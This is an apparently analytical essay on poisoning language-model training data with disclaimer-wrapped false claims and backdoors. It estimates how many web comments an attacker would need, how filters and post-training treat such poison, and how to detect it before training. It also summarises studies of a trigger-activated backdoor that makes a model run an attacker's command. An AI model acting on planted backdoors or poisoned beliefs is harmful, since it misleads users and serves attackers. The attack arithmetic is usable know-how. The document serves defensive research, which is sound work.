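In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, models built specifically for moderation raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because some items fell outside the kinds of harm these models were built to detect.

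### A filter that judges intent

All of these classifiers judge short posts or chats. Mendu and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a filter that judges whole web pages and explicitly considers intent. They prompt GPT-4o to check each page for five kinds of harm and label it safe, topical or toxic. A topical page, such as an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat, discusses something harmful without promoting it. A toxic page promotes or teaches the harm. The filter is meant to remove toxic pages and keep topical ones, which made up 3.4% to 10.6% of the pages in three large web collections.

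Running GPT-4o on every page of a pretraining corpus would be very expensive, so the researchers had it label three million pages and used a selection of them to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier that cheaply approximates GPT-4o's labels.

On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It found only 57% of the toxic pages in the "ideological harm" category, which includes misinformation and conspiracy theories. Many of GPT-4o's and HarmFormer's mistakes were on pages that reported someone's hateful words without endorsing them. Given the same instructions as GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages and Gemma 2 found only 23%.

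A disclaimer should matter most with this sort of filter, because a false claim wrapped in one is designed to look topical. It should matter less for dangerous instructions, because Mendu and colleagues count detailed guides to crime as toxic, and a disclaimer doesn't remove the details.

### Where a disclaimer should help

The table puts the steps together. The last column is a prediction from how each filter works, since none of these studies measured it.

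| Filter | What it reads | Should a disclaimer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The page's layout | No, and it may remove the disclaimer |
| Language check | Words and letter patterns | No |
| Surface-quality rules | Counts of words, symbols and repeated lines | Hardly |
| Duplicate removal | Overlap with other documents | No, and repeated disclaimers may hurt |
| Learned quality classifier | Resemblance to good or educational text | Perhaps a little |
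| Address or word list | The page's address, or single words | No |
| Toxicity classifier | Offensive wording, often in short pieces | A little, if it reads the whole page at once |
| Two-stage hazard filter | Technical terms, then the subject | Hardly, if the threshold is strict |
| Judgement of stance or intent | Whether the author promotes or rejects the content | Yes, especially for false claims |

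*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a direct test, in which 11 language models judged which of two chatbot replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except that one had an added apology. The right answer was a tie, but nine of the models preferred the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the two replies came from different chatbots and had different content, adding an apology changed the results by at most 15 percentage points.

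This shows that a few words can make the same content look safer to a language model. But the models were judging apologies in a chat and choosing between two replies, whereas a filter would judge disclaimers on web pages and decide whether to keep each document. The models were also much older than today's. Unlike the apology, an invented source did not make replies look safer and often made them look worse.

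Researchers could easily test whether a disclaimer changes a filter's decision. They would take documents with each kind of payload and prepare three versions of each, one with no notice, one with a disclaimer and one with a neutral notice of the same length. They would then count how many of each version pass every filter and compare the results with those for honest rebuttals on the same subjects. The neutral notice would show whether the filters respond to the disclaimer's meaning or just to extra polite text. The test wouldn't require training a language model, so it would cost far less than the belief experiments.

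### How much there is to gain

Even without that test, pass rates for documents without disclaimers show the most that a disclaimer could add, which is one divided by the pass rate. The ceilings differ widely:

| Content and filter | Passes without a disclaimer | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, Llama Guard 4 | At least 97.75% | 1.02 times |
| Mixed harmful items, ShieldGemma | 49.8% caught, so 50.2% | 2.0 times |
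| Ideological harm on web pages, GPT-4o | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Mixed harmful items, Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 2.9 times |
| Bad medical advice, GPT-4o | 4.5% | 22 times |

The figures for false facts and medical advice come from the screening test by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, and some of the test items weren't poison. The figures are upper limits on a disclaimer's effect, and a disclaimer can approach them only if the filter responds to it.

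A developer who added a good stance filter to reduce misinformation would remove much more of the poison that has no disclaimer, but would also give poisoners a reason to add disclaimers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses a stance filter to remove documents that promote a false medical claim and keep those that rebut it, and the filter classifies each kind correctly 90% of the time. An attacker adds 500 poisoned documents to the crawl. If they openly promote the claim, about 50 get through. If they carry disclaimers and the filter treats them like real rebuttals, about 450 do.

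The developer could instead use a topic filter that removes everything about the claim:

| Documents | Kept by the stance filter | Kept by the topic filter |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 honest rebuttals | 63,000 | 0 |
| 30,000 honest promotions | 3,000 | 0 |
| 500 poison documents without disclaimers | 50 | 0 |
| 500 poison documents read as rebuttals | 450 | 0 |

With the stance filter, adding a disclaimer lets nine times as many poisoned documents pass. This helps the attacker unless the model then needs more than nine times as many documents to learn the claim. Penman's small experiments suggest that the true factor is well below nine, at least in fine-tuning. If the filter still classified half of the documents with disclaimers as promotions, the gain would shrink, but about 250 would pass, five times as many as without disclaimers.

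If models learn the body of a document and ignore its disclaimer, the 63,000 honest rebuttals in the data could spread the claim far more than the attacker's 450 documents do, unless the rebuttals also teach the correct answer. The attacker's documents would matter more for a claim that nobody else is discussing, but a developer is unlikely to have a filter for a claim like that.

A topic filter that caught 98% of documents on its subject, as the biology word search did in its tests, would let through about 10 of the 500 poison documents, with or without disclaimers. It would also remove nearly all of the 70,000 rebuttals. That loss seems acceptable for a narrow field of hazardous biology, since the filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. It would be much harder to accept for vaccines or elections, because a model that had read almost nothing on the subject would be of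 little use to someone asking whether a rumour was true.

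## Could enough wrapped text reach a real training set, and would its effect last?

An attacker who posts comments across the web could probably get enough text into a training set to plant a simple backdoor. A false belief would probably take far more text, especially on a subject that accurate pages cover well. It is less clear whether the effect would last, because post-training removed most of a planted preference in one study but left a backdoor almost untouched in another. None of these pretraining experiments used disclaimers, so applying their results to wrapped documents involves some guesswork.

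### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues calculated the inclusion probability for public comments, which let outsiders add text to a page that someone else owns. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of a comment section. In the saved pages, they replaced existing comments with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters behind Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3.

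| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on things like length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is

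*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who tried every page in Common Crawl would therefore reach about 0.13% of its documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%).

A disclaimer would hardly change this figure, because the filters assess the whole page and the comment is a small part of it. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the researchers' comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Even a comment that looked ordinary would therefore raise *p* by only about a third. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival.

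A disclaimer could matter more to an attacker who writes the whole page, since the filters would then be judging the attacker's own text.

### How reliable the estimate is

The 0.13% could easily be too high. The researchers replaced comments that were already published, so their test didn't account for spam filters or moderators. Many sites also require an account. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. An attacker limited to those pages would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%. The estimate also starts from pages the crawler has already saved, and a new comment can be included only if the crawler returns to the page after it is posted.

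An attacker who chose pages carefully might still do better than the average. Graf and colleagues also point out that languages with little text online may be easier to saturate. Their figure comes from one open pipeline, and large companies may crawl and filter differently.

Some developers add another step, in which a language model rewrites web pages as cleaner prose. To test its effect, Graf and colleagues split poisoned pages into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia:

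| Poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Content of a harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Trigger meant to unlock harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |

False claims would survive rewriting better than backdoors. If a developer trained only on the rewritten text, *p* would fall to about 0.09% for a claim, while a backdoor with an odd-looking trigger would almost disappear.

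Nobody seems to have tested what rewriting does to a wrapped document. If the rewriting model kept the claim and dropped the disclaimer, the document would become ordinary poisoned data. The rewriting model might instead work the denial into the story, for instance by calling the Quillmere Bridge "a fictional bridge" throughout. That could protect the trained model, since denials seem to work better as part of the story than as a separate label.

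### The dose for a backdoor

The best-known figure for *n*, the number of documents an attack needs, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

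The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and their share of the data made little difference. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers did not test whether either backdoor would survive post-training. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

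### Why a false belief is different

Almost no clean document contains a backdoor trigger, so the poisoned documents are almost the only evidence the model has about what should follow it. More clean text doesn't contradict that evidence, which probably explains why the same 250 documents worked in models trained on very different amounts of data.

A false belief about a real subject has to compete with accurate documents, and a larger training set usually contains more of them. A rough way to write the difference is

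*n* ≈ the larger of *n*₀ and *r* × *T*

*n*₀ is the number of documents needed when nothing contradicts the claim, *T* is the number of accurate documents about it in the training data, and *r* is the number of false documents needed for each accurate one. For a backdoor, *T* is close to zero, so only *n*₀ matters. The same is true of the Quillmere Bridge's date, because the bridge doesn't exist and no accurate page gives a date for it.

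Nobody has measured *r* for pretraining, but Churina and colleagues' small models gave the false answer more than half the time when at least 90% of the statements were false, a ratio of at least nine false statements to each true one. If a nine-to-one ratio held on the web, a claim contradicted by 10,000 accurate documents would need about 90,000 false ones. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 69 million pages.

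This is a simplification, since documents differ in length and clarity, and a model may learn a fact from related facts as well as from direct statements. But it suggests an attacker would do best with an obscure or invented subject, such as a small company or a new product name. A disclaimer probably competes with the false claim mainly when it gives the correct answer.

### How many pages an attacker would need

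Dividing the dose by the inclusion probability gives the number of pages on which an attacker would have to try to post. The belief doses in this table come from the fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues:

| Documents needed | What the dose achieved | Pages to try at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish backdoor, planted in pretraining | 190,000 |
| 2,000 | Belief starting to emerge for some claims | 1.5 million |
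| 10,000 | Strong belief in many plausible claims, on the easier tests | 7.7 million |
| 40,000 | Standard dose in the belief experiments | 31 million |

Most of these pages have no comments, so the attacker would post on only 3.4% of them, or about 6,500 comments for the backdoor and about a million for the largest dose. A program could plausibly post a few thousand comments without attracting much attention. A million comments repeating the same odd claim would be much easier to notice, though perhaps not for any one site owner.

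Both page counts are rough, partly because comments are short. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and those in the belief experiments about 500, while a comment of 37.5 words has only about 50. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, attackers would have to try about 6.5 million pages and post on about 220,000 of them for the backdoor. To match the largest dose in the belief experiments, they would have to try about 300 million pages and post about 10 million comments. A disclaimer also takes up part of each comment. The Quillmere Bridge example in the opening section is about as long as one of these comments, and the disclaimer is 13 of its 37 words.

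Repetition could reduce the number of pages an attacker needs. When Slocum and colleagues trained on fewer documents but repeated them to keep the amount of training fixed, the model still learned the more plausible claims. A developer who repeats high-scoring pages in pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, would also repeat any of the attacker's pages that scored high.

The other reason for caution is that the estimates of how many documents it takes to make a model believe a claim come from fine-tuning. In pretraining, those documents would be spread among trillions of other tokens, and later text could weaken what the model had learned from them. Fewer documents might also have some effect. When Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts at once, its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. If 0.13% of attempted pages got into the data,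 placing 100 documents would take only 77,000 attempts, but the model would usually not believe the claim.

### What pretraining experiments suggest about the dose

The brand experiments by Graf and colleagues give a better idea of how much poisoned pretraining text it takes to instil something like a belief. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with a small amount of poison, in the form of short exchanges that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

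They report the dose as a share of the training data, but the number of poisoned tokens explains the results better. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models read more text, and the same share meant more poison. These two runs contained similar amounts:

| Model | Poison as a share of the data | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the planted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
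| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |

The share of poison differed by a factor of ten, but the effect was about the same. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share. At 50 tokens per comment, 280,000 tokens is about 5,600 comments. Getting that many into the training data would mean trying roughly 4 million pages.

But this was an easy target because the clean models had no settled answer and preferred each company about half the time. The shift was also modest, and the researchers measured it before any post-training.

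Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs that contradicted known facts, such as California being larger than Texas. They used 100 million tokens of poison for 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts. If the tokens were divided equally, each comparison had about a million, which is at the low end of the 1 to 5 million at which beliefs typically emerged in the fine-tuning experiments. Planting a false fact during pretraining may therefore not take vastly more poison than during fine-tuning, at least in models trained on 100 billion tokens. A model trained on trillions of tokens might need more, because its training data would include many more pages giving the correct size of Texas.

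Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of a training set, the share they used. They estimate that an attacker could reach 0.27% through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of an earlier Olmo dataset and people could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia before a snapshot. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The first estimate is a share of tokens and the second is a share of documents, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it now seems that an attacker could control much less of a training set through Wikipedia.

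### Does post-training remove the poison?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on sample conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterward. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. The models also kept their bias on both the product and the factual comparisons. They didn't test smaller doses for these beliefs, so the gibberish result is weak evidence of how small a dose of false facts would last.

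In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed much more. These were the shifts towards the planted company when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens:

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
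| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison in this table imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without chat labels, which is closer to an ordinary web page. The pretrained models learned the preference about as well from plain text, but fine-tuning then removed it almost completely from the two largest models.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more affected. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. After clean post-training, including reinforcement learning, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 92.7% for the largest.

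The form of the poison also mattered. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced a rate of only 3.2% in the largest model, while the 92.7% came from ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding a certain way but not a false belief about what to do. This is relevant to wrapped documents because they also state their claims in prose, although a disclaimer might prevent the model from learning the rule at all.

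The two studies don't directly contradict each other. A preference between two companies can show up in any conversation about them, so general chat training may change it even without mentioning either company. A backdoor affects the model's output only when the trigger appears, so clean post-training data provides little training signal to change it. Hu and colleagues also think larger models better retain rare associations through post-training. However, their measure requires only one success in 32 attempts, which makes a weak effect look larger, and the two sets of models overlap in size only around a billion parameters. Neither study is enough to conclude that the largest commercial models are safe or especially vulnerable.

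At much lower doses, the backdoor nearly disappeared. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. A dose 20 times as large produced only 0.8%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each dose. This backdoor needs far more than the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. An attacker who wants a complex behaviour, or a belief that survives post-training, probably can't rely on 250 being enough.

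### Supplying the dataset directly

Most of this arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who supplies a fine-tuning dataset. Planting 40,000 documents through comments would take 31 million pages, but the same documents would fit in a single file of about 80 megabytes. If a developer chooses the dataset and doesn't filter it, *p* is close to 1. The fine-tuning dose also applies directly, because researchers measured it in this setting.

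The attacker may not have to write 40,000 different documents. For one egregious claim, Slocum and colleagues found that belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000 documents repeated. Repetition reduced belief less for plausible claims. The attacker can't control how many times the developer trains on the data, but can put copies of the documents in the file.

Mixing poisoned examples with clean ones doesn't necessarily weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A false belief might be easier to dilute if the clean examples covered the same subject, but in most fine-tuning datasets they wouldn't, because developers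 usually collect them to teach a task or a style.

Souly and colleagues also note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning through the web.

### The disease that said it was made up

The best-known real case of something like a wrapped document involves bixonimania, an eye condition that doesn't exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with colleagues to see whether chatbots would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted without peer review) that blamed the condition on blue light from screens.

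At least one of the preprints stated, "This entire paper is made up." Among other clues, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of these answers were responses to questions that didn't mention bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that a chatbot would first suggest things like conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania only after ruling them out.

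Osmanovic Thunström thinks the texts reached the models through Common Crawl, which is possible for later models but unlikely to explain the April 2024 answers. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, the first preprint on April 26 and the second in May. Developers normally need months to crawl the web, train a model and release it. Copilot, however, was part of the Bing search engine, and a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page within days of publication. Osmanovic Thunström also told Scientific American that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet.

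The small number of documents supports the same conclusion. Four documents are far fewer than the 250 needed for a gibberish backdoor, and in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, a single document per false fact produced a belief rate of only 8%. But no accurate page contradicts an invented word, so a model might learn a loose link between bixonimania and eyes from very few examples. That would be enough for a plausible guess when someone asks about the word, but it doesn't easily explain why a chatbot would bring it up unprompted.

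This is also a weaker test of disclaimers than it seems. The first preprint appeared at the end of April, so many of that month's answers may have come from the blog posts alone. Even a chatbot that found the preprint may have had access only to its title and summary, and not to the disclaimer in the methods section that said the paper was made up.

To find out whether training played a part, researchers could turn off web search and ask two groups of models about bixonimania: those whose training data ended before March 2024 and those whose data ended later. If only the later models described it as real, training would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

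The case does show how a disclaimer can get lost as people repeat a claim. Some researchers cited the preprints, apparently without reading them, and one peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted that article in March 2026. Until then, crawlers could collect the claim from a more credible source, without the disclaimer. An attacker could benefit from the same process without posting anything more, because each person who repeats the claim in writing and omits the disclaimer adds an unwrapped copy.

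### Retracted papers

Retracted research offers a test without live search. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a retraction notice, but copies of the original often stay online. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. The journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they could rely only on the prompt and their training.

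| Model | Retracted papers it called retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% |

The models had learned something about retractions. They almost never called a valid paper retracted, and they tended to identify the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of them, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the reasons they gave were often wrong, even for correct answers.

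These results don't show that the models treated the retracted findings as true, because Thelwall asked only about the papers' status. The models often answered that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, as if relying on the prompt and not on what they had learned in training. An earlier study that Thelwall cites is more relevant, since it suggested that open models running offline might never take a retraction into account when answering a question about the research.

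A retraction is also harder to learn than a disclaimer. The notice is usually a separate document, so a model has to connect it to a paper that appeared elsewhere in its training data, perhaps in many copies. The models usually handled the label correctly when it was in the prompt. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text of these papers answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

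## How could wrapped poison be detected before training?

Developers could look for wrapped poison in several ways before training, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on wrapped documents. The most promising is to group documents by the claims they contain, because a poisoner has to repeat a claim many times, even if each copy looks innocent. If a group looks suspicious, the most direct check is to train a small model on it and test what the model learned. Detecting poison by judging one document at a time is harder, because poisoned documents are so rare.

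### One real flag in 4,200

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. A very good detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones:

real flags = 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238

false flags = 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

About one flag in 4,200 is correct. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in four million.

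The developer could instead delete everything the detector flags. That would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, far too few for the backdoor, which failed even with 100. An attacker would then have to get about 5,000 documents into the corpus for 250 to survive. So a detector can be useful even if nearly all of its flags are false. False alarms matter more if the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, or if the wrongly flagged text is mainly valuable. The second problem is serious here because honest fact-checks are the documents that most resemble wrapped poison.

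### Scoring the body without its disclaimer

If a disclaimer gets a document past a filter, removing the disclaimer should change the filter's score. A developer could test for this in three steps:

1. A language model, or a small classifier trained on its labels, marks any passage that rejects the rest of the document.
2. The existing filter scores the document twice, with and without that passage.
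3. The developer flags documents whose harm score rises sharply when the passage is gone.

Deleting any passage can change a document's score slightly, so the developer should also delete a neutral passage of the same length for comparison. Only documents with a disclaimer need to be filtered again, but the developer has to search the whole corpus for disclaimers. This method is only a proposal.

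Its main weakness is that honest rebuttals also depend on their disclaimers to pass the filter, so a large change in score is not enough to identify poison. In the earlier example, a stance filter kept 63,000 honest rebuttals and 450 poisoned documents that looked like rebuttals. If all their scores rose sharply, only one flagged document in 141 would be poison. The method would also miss documents whose denial runs through the whole story, since there is no separate passage to remove, although such denials may protect the model better.

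The method also needs a filter that flags the body. The content screens in *Knowingly Wrong* flagged at most about 2% of false-fact answers that had no disclaimer, so the two scores would usually be the same for claims like those. The method should work better for openly harmful content. For detailed dangerous instructions, the developer could ignore the comparison and use the body's score alone, since a warning doesn't make the instructions less usable.

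### Rebuttals of a claim that nobody makes

A poisoner who wants a model to believe in the Quillmere Bridge may need thousands of documents about it. If all of them have disclaimers, the corpus will contain many documents that deny the story and none that assert it. This is unusual, because people mostly rebut claims that somebody has made. A developer could look for the imbalance as follows:

1. A language model lists the claims in each document and notes whether the document asserts or rejects each one.
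2. A program turns each claim into a vector of numbers and groups claims whose vectors are close together.
3. The program counts the documents in each group that assert the claim and the documents that reject it.
4. People review the groups with many rejections and hardly any assertions.

Nobody seems to have tried this on poisoned data, but researchers have used similar grouping to study disinformation. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, had language models extract claims from collections of articles, adverts and social media posts, group them and label each group. They compared two grouping methods. One clusters similar claims, and the other links statements through the people and things they mention, then looks for tightly connected communities.

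Both methods found useful groups, but clustering had two weaknesses. In a collection with two main topics, it could reduce one to 2% of the labels. It also couldn't produce a label from a single claim. With the network method, 30 to 62% of labels came from single claims, and human annotators recognised many of these as disinformation. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) clustered fact-checkers' claims partly because clustering leaves out isolated ones. Missing isolated claims matters less for poison, since an attack needs repetition. But when *Anecdoctoring* clustered claims from several countries together, most clusters drew at least 80% of their claims from one language and place, so an attack in several languages might be split into several smaller groups.

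Scale is a bigger problem. The largest collection that Upravitelev and colleagues grouped had 28,945 texts. A random sample of that size from the billion-document corpus would have less than a 1% chance of containing a poisoned document, so the developer would have to group the whole corpus or narrow it down first. The developer could keep only pages that discuss something harmful without promoting it. But even at the lowest share of such pages that Mendu and colleagues found, about 34 million documents would remain, more than a thousand times as many as Upravitelev and colleagues grouped.

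### How grouping changes the arithmetic

Grouping helps because reviewers judge claims instead of documents. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 100,000 claims in the corpus each have at least 100 documents rejecting them. With the same error rates as before, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of these claims and have a 95% chance of flagging the poisoned one. Reviewers could read a few documents for each flagged claim and finish within days.

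Grouping can also make a weak document detector useful. Suppose a detector catches only 10% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag about 25 documents in a group of 250 poisoned ones, but an average of 0.25 in a group of 250 clean ones. Fewer than one clean group in 100,000 would have five or more flags. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, but a detector that misjudges one honest rebuttal of a claim will probably misjudge similar ones. The real gain would therefore be smaller, though it could still be large.

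*TraceGuard* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training data made of images and captions. Each poisoned pair can look plausible, but the pairs have to push the model in the same direction, so they tend to share some feature, which might be a phrase that appears with otherwise unrelated images. The method looks for such relationships across the whole dataset and doesn't require training the model under attack. For wrapped documents, the shared feature would be the claim.

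The developer would have to count assertions before applying a stance filter, because after filtering, every well-refuted rumour would look a little like an attack. In the earlier example, the crawl contained 70,000 honest rebuttals and 30,000 honest promotions of a medical claim, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The stance filter removed most of the promotions, which raised the ratio to 21 to 1.

Some honest corrections would look suspicious even in the raw crawl. A rumour may have spread in private messages that crawlers can't see, or the pages that made it may have disappeared. Textbooks also correct mistakes that nobody defends in print. The imbalance test would also miss an attack that uses a false claim other people already make. It doesn't suit harmful behaviours or accurate dangerous instructions, because people don't normally argue about them as claims. Grouping could still reveal many near-identical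 examples of these.

### Where the text came from, and when

Graf and colleagues propose three checks that don't depend on the text's content, but tested none of them. A developer could remove user comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. It could flag or give less weight to pages that let people post without an account. It could also compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user content as riskier.

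Filtering comments separately would keep the rest of a page from hiding a bad comment. It should also take fairly little work. Graf and colleagues found the publishing system WordPress on 85.2% of pages with comments, so an extractor that handled a few common systems would cover most pages with comments. Comparing snapshots requires earlier copies of each page, which Common Crawl often has. The comparison could also help against the well-timed Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues described.

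These checks wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the page, and a new page has no earlier snapshot to compare with. Active forums constantly get new comments, so flagging text just because it is new would produce many false alarms. Removing all comments would also remove useful technical answers that may not appear anywhere else.

Giving less weight to untrusted sources can fail if the penalty is too small. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this defense on an AI agent's memory, a store of notes the agent searches to answer questions. Plain false statements made up 1.2% of the notes and reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The system ranked notes from untrusted sources lower, but its default penalty was too small to make a measurable difference.

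A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted notes were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%, because the penalty kept every useful note out of the results. Karunanidhi concludes that no penalty size works well in this system and suggests instead limiting how much space untrusted notes take up, though this is also untested. A similar rule for training data might limit the share of documents about any one claim that come from anonymous posts. This would do little harm to widely covered subjects but could remove most of the text about an obscure one.

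### Checking claims against trusted sources

A content screen can recognise an insult or a malicious instruction from the text alone, but it usually can't tell whether a plain statement is true. The memory system that Karunanidhi tested caught 83% of hidden instructions in one set of tests, but accepted all 360 false statements. To find those, a filter has to compare each claim with a source outside the document.

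Finding evidence about a claim can be easier than using it to judge the claim correctly. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which systems searched scientific abstracts for evidence about claims on climate change. For all but one of the claims, at least one system had a relevant abstract among its top five results. But climate change is heavily studied, and evidence may be harder to find on other subjects. Without such evidence, language models agreed only weakly with human annotators about which documents from Poison Fountain were defective.

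Looking up and judging every claim in a billion documents would be very expensive, so it would make more sense to check each group of claims once. Checking a document's body would also reject honest fact-checks, so the result is useful mainly in combination with other signs, such as a claim that nobody else makes.

Checking claims against trusted sources fails for subjects those sources don't cover, which are also the easiest to poison. No encyclopedia has an opening date for the fictional Quillmere Bridge, and none is likely to mention that the bridge doesn't exist. If the checker treated every claim without a trusted source as false, it would reject most true information about small towns and new products. Trusted sources can also be wrong, and a checker that relied on the peer-reviewed article about bixonimania would have accepted the condition as real.

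### Training a small model and asking it questions

A developer can also train a small model on a sample of the data and question it before the full run. This is the only method here that directly measures what a model learns from the data, so it doesn't rely on a reader whom a disclaimer might mislead. It works only if the sample contains the poison, the small model learns roughly what the large one would, and the developer asks the right questions.

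A random sample would usually contain too little poison. A 1% sample of the billion documents would include only two or three of the 250 poisoned ones. A sample can also underestimate the effect when the share of poison is the same. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, at a poison share of 0.001%, the preference shifted by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much text. Training the largest model took about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips, so running a test that size for every suspicious claim would be expensive.

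It would be better to fine-tune a small model on all the documents from a suspicious group. The developer can also use the documents to decide what to ask the model. A model trained on the Quillmere documents should answer that the bridge is fictional, and if it gives a date instead, the documents are dangerous whoever wrote them. The test can't distinguish an attack from badly written fact-checks, but a developer who only wants a model with accurate beliefs may not need to know which it is. The test would also overstate the danger of some groups, because fine-tuning on these documents alone can teach a model a claim that it would not learn if they were scattered through a full corpus.

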